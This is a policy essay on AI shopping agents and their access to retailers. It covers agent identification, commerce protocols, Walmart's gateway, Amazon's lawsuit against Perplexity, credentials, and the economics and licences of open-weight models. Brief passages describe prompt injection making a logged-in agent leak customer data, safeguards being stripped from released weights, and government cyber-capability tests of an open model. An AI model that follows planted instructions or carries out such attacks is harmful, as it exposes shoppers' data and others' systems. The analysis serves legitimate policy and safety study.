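Suppose an agent running on the shopper's own laptop wants to buy the $139 headphones. The shop first has to work out what kind of visitor it has. Every program that requests a web page gives a name, such as a version of Chrome, but the name can be false. The shop can also check whether the request comes from a home connection or a data centre, and how fast the visitor clicks. These checks make it fairly easy to spot an agent like Muse, which works from Meta's cloud, but it is much harder to distinguish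 the shopper from an agent that uses the shopper's own browser and internet address.

A digital signature is more reliable. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to check who sent them. The signature doesn't show whether the operator is honest or whether the model resists prompt injection, so a cautious shop will want someone it trusts to vouch for the operator.

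The shop then applies its own rules, under which it may let the agent buy, let it only read pages, or refuse it. The shop can post a notice asking automated visitors to stay away, but a program can ignore it. The shop can also enforce its rules by making visitors solve puzzles, blocking IP addresses, or closing accounts.

An agent that a shop accepts may need access to the shopper's account. The simplest way is to use the shopper's password, which lets the agent do everything the shopper can do. A safer way is for the shopper to sign in on the shop's own page and grant the agent limited permission, which the shopper can later withdraw.

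At checkout, the agent can enter an ordinary card number, and the purchase will look like any other to the bank. If the agent uses a card network's agent scheme, the shop makes further checks. Mastercard's guide for merchants includes tests of whether the shop's systems respond correctly to authenticated agents, reject purchases outside the shopper's registered instructions and verify the signature on the payment credential. An agent that can't authenticate itself would fail these checks even if the shop's pages were open to everyone.

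### Who approves agents under each scheme?

Several companies have built standard ways for agents to deal with shops. The rules for some of these are public, but a shop doesn't have to do business with an agent that follows them.

| Scheme | Can an independent developer build for it? | Who can turn the agent away? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Yes, the specification is public | Each shop |
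| Universal Commerce Protocol (Google and retailers) | Yes, the specification is public | Each shop |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | Yes, but the network must recognise the agent | The network, the card's issuer and the shop |
| Walmart Agent Gateway | By invitation during the test phase | Walmart |

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 under an open-source licence, so a small firm can write an agent that uses it without asking OpenAI. But under the published specification, the agent sends an access key with its requests, which work only if the shop accepts that key. A shop that adopted the protocol to reach ChatGPT's users has no duty to accept keys from anyone else. A household that runs its own agent is even less likely than a small firm to have an arrangement with the shop.

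Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to Biometric Update's *With Gemini integration, Walmart joins effort to infuse AI*. The protocol covers the whole purchase and works with other standards, including the Agent Payments Protocol. In the version published in January 2026, a shop lists what it supports at a standard web address, and the agent points the shop to a similar profile. The two then use the options they both support. An independent agent can publish its profile without Google's approval, though the shop may still decline to sell to it.

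Even if a shop accepts an agent, the agent may not keep control of the purchase. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket. If Walmart treated an agent advocate the same way, the advocate could choose the headphones, but Sparky would handle the last stage and could suggest a case or a warranty.

Unlike the two protocols, Visa and Mastercard offer a single approval that many shops can rely on. They register the companies behind agents and give shops a way to recognise those agents. A firm building an agent advocate could apply once to a card network instead of making hundreds of separate requests to shops. But the networks designed these schemes for companies, and a household with its own harness has no obvious way to join except through a registered firm.

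Retailers are also moving into agent payments. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that OnePay, a wallet associated with Walmart, adopted the Agent Payments Protocol and will help Google's agents apply the spending limits and merchant restrictions that users set.

### What Walmart offers

Walmart has described its conditions for agents in more detail than most retailers. On October 21, its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced the Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and a set of terms for agents. The gateway gives agents a direct software connection, so they don't have to click through pages designed for people. The profiles, which Walmart planned to launch by late November, give each agent its own place in a customer's account.

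*Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) describes how customers link an agent to Walmart and control its purchases. The customer starts in the agent's app. The first time the agent shops through the gateway, Walmart creates a profile for it, and the customer signs in to Walmart to approve the link. The customer can require approval for every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can switch the agent off at any time. Walmart has not explained whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. The account shows the agent's purchases separately from the customer's own.

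These controls are useful and would work equally well for an agent built on an open-weight model. But customers can use them only with an agent that Walmart has let into the gateway. Agent builders have to request access to what Walmart calls an early, invitation-only programme, and Walmart will block agents that break its terms. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the test phase will start with companies and developers. Someone who has built an agent at home could perhaps apply as a developer, but Walmart would decide whether to admit the agent.

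The gateway also limits what agents can learn about shoppers. Agents never see card details, and according to a Ukrainian report, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), customers can have an agent buy their usual brands without giving it their purchase history. This protects shoppers from an agent that leaks data, but it also leaves Walmart with a fuller record of the shopper than the agent has. An advocate might not learn that the shopper once returned a pair with a tight headband unless the shopper mentions it.

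### Which retailers refuse agents, and why

By late 2026 large retailers had chosen very different policies.

| Retailer | Policy towards outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them |
| Tapestry, a fashion company | Sells through Google's AI tools, but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Home Depot | Admits agents that identify themselves and their customer |
| Walmart | Works with Muse, ChatGPT and Gemini, and is testing its gateway with invited developers |
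| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |

PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) attributes Home Depot's condition to its chief information officer, Angie Brown. The retailer was discussing with Meta how Muse should identify itself. Meta has an advantage in such talks because people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by late October, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). A new firm with 5,000 users might not get a meeting. Сизов reports that some travel and booking sites have also blocked agents altogether.

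Amazon blocked Muse in September. People who sent it to Amazon saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate the company's conditions of use. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI while promoting its own Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

Security is one plausible reason for a block. An agent logged in to a customer's account can see addresses and past orders, and a planted instruction could make it leak them. But security can't easily explain the whole policy, since Amazon's own Buy for Me agent buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

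Advertising is another reason a shop might refuse such an agent. Sellers pay Amazon for prominent positions, which influence agents too. An agent advocate would have good reason to use a harness that re-sorted the results by price and rating, which would remove much of the advantage the sellers had paid for.

An outside agent also limits what a shop can learn about its customers. When people browse Amazon themselves, Amazon can record which headphones they looked at and rejected. When an agent compares ten shops and buys from one, each shop sees only part of the comparison, while the agent's operator sees all of it.

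These reasons apply less to shops that sell few advertisements. PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents, so a small headphone maker might welcome an advocate that sends it buyers for free. But many such shops aren't ready for agents. In another PYMNTS report, only 15% of merchants had product data that agents could read. For now, agents have to use small shops' ordinary web pages to include them.

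### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal test of a shop's right to refuse agents is Amazon's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, filed in a federal court in California in November 2025. The suit concerns Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which has an optional assistant that can search Amazon, fill a cart and buy things from the user's account.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon claimed that Perplexity's assistant violated Amazon's terms of service by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon argued that Perplexity had therefore broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

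To win a civil claim under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The customers had agreed to Comet's visits, but an earlier case suggested that this might not matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures' access was unauthorised once it continued after a letter telling it to stop.

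The trial court followed that approach on March 9, 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a commentary that called this "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents.

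Perplexity appealed, and much of the argument was about who enters Amazon's computers when the Comet browser shops. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and the open-source AI group EleutherAI, supported Perplexity by pointing out that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

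Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another possible analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker doubted that a 1986 law was suited to the question.

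On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026). Rijo (2026) explains their reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Under the federal law, whoever accesses a computer must be a person. The assistant is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, which does not count as accessing Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges did not decide which side's analogy was better.

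Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban. The case went back to the trial court.

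### What the ruling means for an agent run at home

The ruling removes a serious legal threat, but it doesn't require any shop to admit an agent. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service and use technical barriers, and it blocked Muse the month after the ruling. It might also close the account of a customer who keeps sending an agent, which would be a serious loss for someone with years of orders and a subscription.

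Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts presented. One important fact was that Comet runs on the user's computer. Muse contacts the shop from a computer that Meta runs. A court could see that as access by Meta, which would make the case more like *Power Ventures*.

The case for allowing an open-weight agent on a home computer is stronger than the case for Comet, because the browser, the harness and the model all belong to the user and no company sends instructions from outside. The case would be weaker if the model and the browser both ran on a firm's rented server. A firm that wanted to stay close to the Comet ruling could host only the model and leave the browser on the shopper's computer. The advantage comes from where the browser runs, since the ruling concerned a company's agent that depended on that company's own servers,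 so a shopper using a closed model can have it too.

### Could the law force shops to open?

Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to restrict agent advocates however they can, and propose that competition regulators step in. Regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the pages that people use, and "perhaps even" require platforms to provide a direct interface for properly authorised agents. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms.

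A ban on blocking is hard to enforce. A shop could keep its pages formally open but change their layout every week, or show a CAPTCHA to every visitor who browses quickly. It could also describe every refusal as a fraud check, which would sometimes be accurate.

A required interface would be more dependable for agents, but the shop would control what it contained. If the website offered the headphones at $129 and the interface listed them at $139, the agent would have access but miss the lower price. A useful rule would therefore have to require the interface to match the website on products, prices, discounts and delivery terms, and someone would have to check regularly that it did.

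Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms in the United States to admit users' agents, but it is still a proposal. For now, the Comet ruling protects some agents from hacking claims in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Amazon's home state of Washington.

The EU already regulates Amazon's marketplace under the Digital Markets Act of 2022. The act entitles users, and companies they authorise, to continuous access to the data that users generate on such a platform. An agent advocate in Europe could use this to obtain a shopper's order history, which would make it easier to leave Amazon's own assistant. As adopted, the act does not specifically require marketplaces to accept orders from a customer's agent. In December 2025, the European Commission also opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's policy of excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp's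 business service.

Banking offers a closer model. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed firms read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees, without first requiring a contract with the bank. In 2017, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the country's nine largest banks to build common interfaces for this purpose. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets British ministers create similar schemes in other sectors. A similar scheme for shopping would require large shops to serve any licensed agent, and a public authority rather than the shop would decide who got a licence.

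Getting a licence also takes time and money. Banks deal with licensed firms, not with software that a customer wrote at home, so copying this system would help a small company that hosts an open-weight model far more than a household that runs one.

### The shops' objections

Retailers could reasonably object to such duties. A thief with a stolen password can also use a bot, and if an agent hides what it is, the shop can't easily tell whether it is acting for a thief or a real customer, and may have to bear the loss. This risk supports Home Depot's demand that agents identify themselves and their customer, and it makes concealment the weakest point in Perplexity's conduct as Amazon describes it. But it isn't a reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself and has a verified customer behind it.

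Agents may also put a heavy load on a shop's servers. If an agent comparing headphones opens ten pages at each of 20 shops and buys from one, the other 19 serve 190 pages without making a sale. Agents still place very few orders, but they could make up a much larger share of visits. Shops could limit requests or charge a small fee above a free allowance, which would address this without a ban. A direct interface would also help, since it can send a price without the page's pictures and menus.

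The objection from property rights is broader. A shop pays for its site, its product data and its servers, and in most trades a business can choose whom it deals with. A shopkeeper who lays out a store so that customers will pass the displays might reasonably object to a law that lets robots go straight to one shelf. But customers have always been free to ignore the displays or bring a knowledgeable friend.

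The harm from a refusal depends mainly on the size of the shop. If a small headphone shop turns an agent away, the agent can try another, but if a marketplace with a large share of all purchases refuses it, the shopper may often miss the best offer, and other shops have less reason to compete for agents. A duty limited to the largest platforms, like the one in Warner's bill, would address most of the harm and leave small shops free to refuse agents.

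### Would credentials open the market?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that shops and other agents need to know whom they are dealing with. They propose credentials that describe an agent's architecture, abilities, tools and the actions it can take. A further identifier, probably anonymised, would link the agent to a person or company accountable for what it does. Some credentials could certify that the agent has a duty of loyalty to the user.

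They also propose clearinghouses, independent services that would handle agents' transactions much as card networks handle payments. A clearinghouse would monitor for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, and offer a remedy when an agent misbehaved. Users could tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold certain credentials, or only with agents of equal ability, so that a buyer's weak agent didn't have to bargain with a seller's strong one. Public or private standards bodies, such as NIST, would support the technical rules.

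A clearinghouse could become another platform even if its only function is to approve agents, because it could still refuse them, charge too much or write rules that suit its largest members. Kapoor and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking it would not. They reason that platforms get their power from bundling many functions, and a clearinghouse would have only one. But the companies now building the approval layer do bundle functions. Google helped write a commerce protocol and runs Gemini. Walmart runs a shop, an assistant and the gateway that other assistants must pass through.

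The effect of credentials would depend on who issued them. If every shop approved agents separately, a small firm that spent ten hours on each application would need 2,000 hours to apply to 200 shops, or about a year of one person's work. Meta could easily pay for that work, and shops would approach Meta anyway. Four companies already account for nearly all the agent orders that Forter recorded, so a shop could approve only those four and lose very little business.

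Card networks could reduce the 200 applications to one or two. They earn money from payments, which gives them a reason to admit many agents, and they have long experience with fraud. But a firm they rejected would lose access to many shops at once, so it would need published criteria and a way to appeal.

What the credential certifies matters just as much for open-weight models. If it covers the model and harness, a shopper who retrains the model or changes a few lines of the harness could lose approval, along with much of the benefit of having the weights. A shop could also use the credential's description of the architecture to refuse all open-weight models. A credential that covers only the person would avoid both problems. The shopper's bank could confirm that a key belongs to a real customer with a valid card who accepts responsibility for orders up to $450. The shop would learn what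 it needs to know about payment, and the shopper could change the model every week. This would not protect the shopper from a badly made agent, but the shop doesn't need to provide that protection.

Credentials could open the market if several independent bodies issued them using public criteria, at least one kind was available to individuals, and the largest shops had to accept them. The last condition is the hardest to meet without a law, because a shop with a large advertising business gains little by accepting an agent that ignores advertisements. As of late 2026, however, Walmart invites the developers it wants, Home Depot is negotiating with Meta, and Amazon admits its own agents. Under such arrangements, credentials would mostly help shops recognise the large companies' agents and turn away the rest.

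## Will capable open models keep being released?

Even if the largest shops had to admit independent agents, a small firm that had built its agent on Kimi K3.1 Pro could hardly afford to train a successor to the model. It could keep its copy, but it would depend on Moonshot or another company to release a new one.

If open-model releases stopped now, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow from about three months to about 15 months by December 2027. On Mozilla's measure of task length, the closed models' lead would grow from 1.74 times to about 7 times after 11 months without a new open model.

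If capable open models stopped being released, shopping agents running on the old ones would fall behind in bargaining sooner than in simple price comparison, and attacks on the old weights would keep working. Firms could slow the decline by improving the software around the model or retraining their copy for shopping. But a platform that expected no new open model would have less to fear from customers leaving, and could steer them more.

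One capable release is enough, whoever makes it. If four makers each had a 40% chance of stopping within two years, and decided independently, all four would stop only about 2.6% of the time. But their decisions aren't independent, because a single decision by the Chinese or US government could affect many of them at once. In Mozilla's list of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

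### Who releases weights, and why?

Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that many of the leading open models came from platform companies, including Meta, Google and Alibaba. They warned that access to the most capable models depended on "the whims of Silicon Valley executives" and, for Chinese models, on the leadership of the Communist Party. They also doubted that Meta or Google would welcome agents that used their models to take revenue from their platforms.

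Some of the leading makers have changed since then, but several still have a business that independent shopping agents could hurt.

| Maker | Recent flagship | Weights | Business that shopping agents could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Released | Shop and advertising |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Not released | Online marketplaces |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Released | Advertising and its own agent, Muse |
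| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Released in November | No large shop or advertising business |
| Mistral | Large 4, October 2026 | Released | No large shop or advertising business |

Amazon says it released Ergo because customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Its commercial motive has to be inferred, but the evidence points to its cloud business. In July its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were moving to cheaper open models. Amazon can earn money from those companies by renting them computers, whichever model they choose. It has also tuned Ergo for its own chips, and Millward reports that a version in limited preview runs about five times as fast on the newest of them.

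The release also does Amazon's shop very little harm. A rival could build a shopping agent on Ergo, but Amazon would still block it from its shop. The agent could only take customers to other shops, which agents built on other models can do anyway. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Amazon Ergo* that Ergo understands text but not images or screenshots. An agent that uses it would have to read the text of a shop's pages or use a commerce protocol, and couldn't judge headphones from a photograph.

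Alibaba, by contrast, has become more restrictive. In August it still offered the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but with new conditions for large businesses, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without weights and claimed that it rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is likely because free models helped Alibaba win users while it was behind, but it can earn more by selling access to a model that competes with the best. One launch doesn't establish a policy, though, and Alibaba could still release the weights of Qwen4-Max, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it.

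Moonshot makes its money from AI and has no marketplace to protect. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the company's flagship, so Moonshot is releasing its best model. Open weights probably help it reach customers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot also wants a share of what other companies earn by hosting its models. According to Huxiu, it had discussed shares of up to 30% with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean, but by August the talks had not produced significant confirmed revenue. If they never do, Moonshot may find Alibaba's course attractive.

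Other Chinese developers have found that they can give a model away and still charge more for running it. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence while raising its own peak-hour prices by 350%. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and Huxiu reports that usage still grew by 400%. Customers could have run the models themselves, but most would have had to rent and maintain the servers.

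Meta has changed its policy on open models more than once. It was among the leaders of open development with its Llama models, then kept its new flagship, Muse Spark, closed before releasing Muse Spark Open. Meta sells advertising, so a free model presumably takes more revenue from competitors that sell access to their models than from Meta. Meta may also be giving away only what it can spare, though this too is an inference. On Amazon's private software tasks, Muse Spark Open succeeded 28.1% of the time and Ergo 65.4%. A firm that builds on Meta's open model therefore gets a much weaker model than Ergo and risks Meta changing its policy again.

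Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 in late October. It probably hopes to attract European businesses and governments that don't want to depend on American platforms or Chinese laboratories. Large 4 succeeded on 39.4% of Amazon's private programming tasks, well behind Ergo and K3.1 Pro. The gap could be smaller in shopping, which the tasks don't measure, and Amazon ran the tests itself. Mistral is one of only two makers in the table without a large shop or advertising business, and the other is Chinese.

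### Could a licence stop a rival shopping agent?

Kapoor and colleagues expected licences to stop such agents, because they thought Meta and Google would "likely" prohibit the use of their models to take revenue from their platforms. No such clause appears in published accounts of the main licences from 2026. The makers have instead restricted the business of hosting their models for others.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Other terms |
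|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Companies that sell access to the model, if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Acceptable-use policy; a copy of the licence must go with the model |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to the model, if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Explicit exemption for use inside a company |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that run the model as a service above a $20 million threshold | Acceptable-use policy; "Built with Muse" label |
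| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | Standard Apache 2.0 licence |

For Ergo and K3, the threshold counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, not only earnings from the model. In Huxiu's example, a start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from hosting models needs no agreement, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one as soon as it starts to host K3.

A firm that offers a shopping agent isn't selling access to a model in this sense. According to Cornelißen, Ergo's limit doesn't apply to a company that uses the model for features of its own product, such as a support chat. A shopping app appears to be the same kind of use. The firm would need an agreement only if it grew large and also let other developers send requests to its copy.

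The restriction could still affect the agent through its host. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, so a small firm would normally pay someone else to run it. If the host belongs to a large group, it needs Amazon's agreement, and Amazon could refuse or demand a fee that the agent's customers would ultimately pay. Smaller hosts don't need its agreement. Huxiu puts the 2025 revenue of SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, at about $7.7 million, far below the threshold.

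An agent firm could also use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. But KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* (2026) points out that Amazon's general cloud terms then apply instead of the open-weight licence. The firm would be Amazon's customer, much as if it used a closed model. To benefit from the open weights, it has to run them elsewhere, which Amazon allows.

The effects of acceptable-use policies are harder to predict. Ergo's policy forbids fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking anti-hacking laws by sending an agent into customers' accounts, so it might argue that an Ergo agent violates this policy if it enters Amazon's shop despite a block. This is speculative, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling would make the argument harder. The policy also requires human oversight when the model is used for consequential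 decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, which might affect an agent that chooses loans but not one that shops for headphones.

Later licences could be stricter. Moonshot's download page lists K3.1 Pro under a separate licence, so K3's terms may not all carry over. Huxiu reports that some of the new Chinese licence conditions cover AI work assistants as well as hosting. A shopping agent may not count as a work assistant, but model makers could write similar conditions for shopping agents.

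A firm could respond to a stricter licence by keeping the previous version under its original terms. This would be safest with a model under Apache 2.0, which grants permission irrevocably as long as the user follows its conditions. However, Alibaba reserves that licence for smaller models like Qwen3.8-27B. Small models are easier to run and come with fewer conditions, but shops can also steer them more easily.

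### Misuse of released weights

The main safety objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If criminals use a closed model, its maker can close their accounts or add a filter. Once they have the weights, the maker can do neither, and the criminals can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Ergo came out on December 1, and Cornelißen writes that by the next day people were sharing versions on the website Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. The licence forbids this, but Amazon can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

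Hacking has received the most attention. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models received 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser and had to turn each into a working attack. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

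The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

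K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. The comparison therefore shows that K3 is less capable at hacking, but it may understate how useful K3 is to criminals, who would face those outer safeguards only on the closed models.

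A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks before it released K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only a small part of the gain.

A rule against releasing models above a certain level of hacking skill could leave independent agents with only small or old models. Shoppers don't need a model that can hack, but the large general models that are best at shopping also tend to be best at programming, which helps with hacking.

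The case for release is also strong. With open models, businesses can keep their data on their own machines, and researchers can examine and harden the models, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama. A ban in one country would stop law-abiding firms from using open models, but it wouldn't remove the copies that criminals already have or stop releases elsewhere. As long as closed models are better at hacking, a well-resourced attacker who can get around their safeguards gains little from an open one.

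Delaying the release of the weights is a possible compromise. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The two institutes published their assessment on July 23, so the public knew something about the risk before the release became irreversible. Neither institute could have made a Chinese company wait. A longer delay would give testers and defenders more time but would lengthen the capability lag by the same amount.

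### What governments might do

American politicians worry about who makes the models as well as what they can do. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

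A shopping app falls outside both of those areas. But it needs a bank or card network, which might prefer partners that don't use Chinese models if it expected stricter rules. The strongest American replacement is Amazon's Ergo, which is further behind the closed models. A policy meant to reduce dependence on China could therefore make independent shopping agents more dependent on Amazon, the largest online retailer, unless it also produced good American models from companies that aren't retailers.

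Mozilla reported in September that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it". A ban could be effective without erasing any copies. A hobbyist could keep using a forbidden model at home with little chance of discovery, but a firm with a public product, investors and a payment partner could not. Kapoor and colleagues rely on such firms to build agents for everyone else, so the fact that nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy protects only hobbyist use, the least important part of their plan.

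The Chinese government could also interrupt the supply by telling its companies not to release their best models abroad. Copies already abroad would still work, but foreigners might not be able to download successors to the seven Chinese models on OpenRouter's August list.

### Could public models fill the gap?

Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund open models, so that access doesn't depend on companies or on China. They consider affordable computing just as important, because models good enough for an agent advocate may remain too large to run on people's own devices.

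A consortium trained Switzerland's fully open national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Ergo, and performed roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. So when it came out, it was at least a year behind the best open-weight models and further behind the closed ones.

Other unusually open projects have struggled to keep up. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues described the models of the non-profit institute Ai2 as less capable. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded on only 4.1% of Amazon's private software tasks. NVIDIA has plenty of money and chips, so funding alone may not close the gap. Publishing training data also limits which texts a developer can safely use.

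A model like Apertus might manage simple price comparisons, but it would be a poor choice for bargaining or for dealing with shops that try to steer agents. Its developers earn no advertising revenue or sellers' commissions from it, but they depend on public funding, and a government that loses interest can stop paying for the next version, just as a company can.

Public money might achieve more for shoppers if it were spent on adapting existing models rather than training new ones from scratch. A public body could take the best available open-weight model, test it for brand preferences, train it to resist prompt injection and steering, and offer it to small firms at cost. Otherwise, each firm would have to repeat that work with every new model. But the public body would still need companies like Moonshot or Amazon to release models it could adapt.
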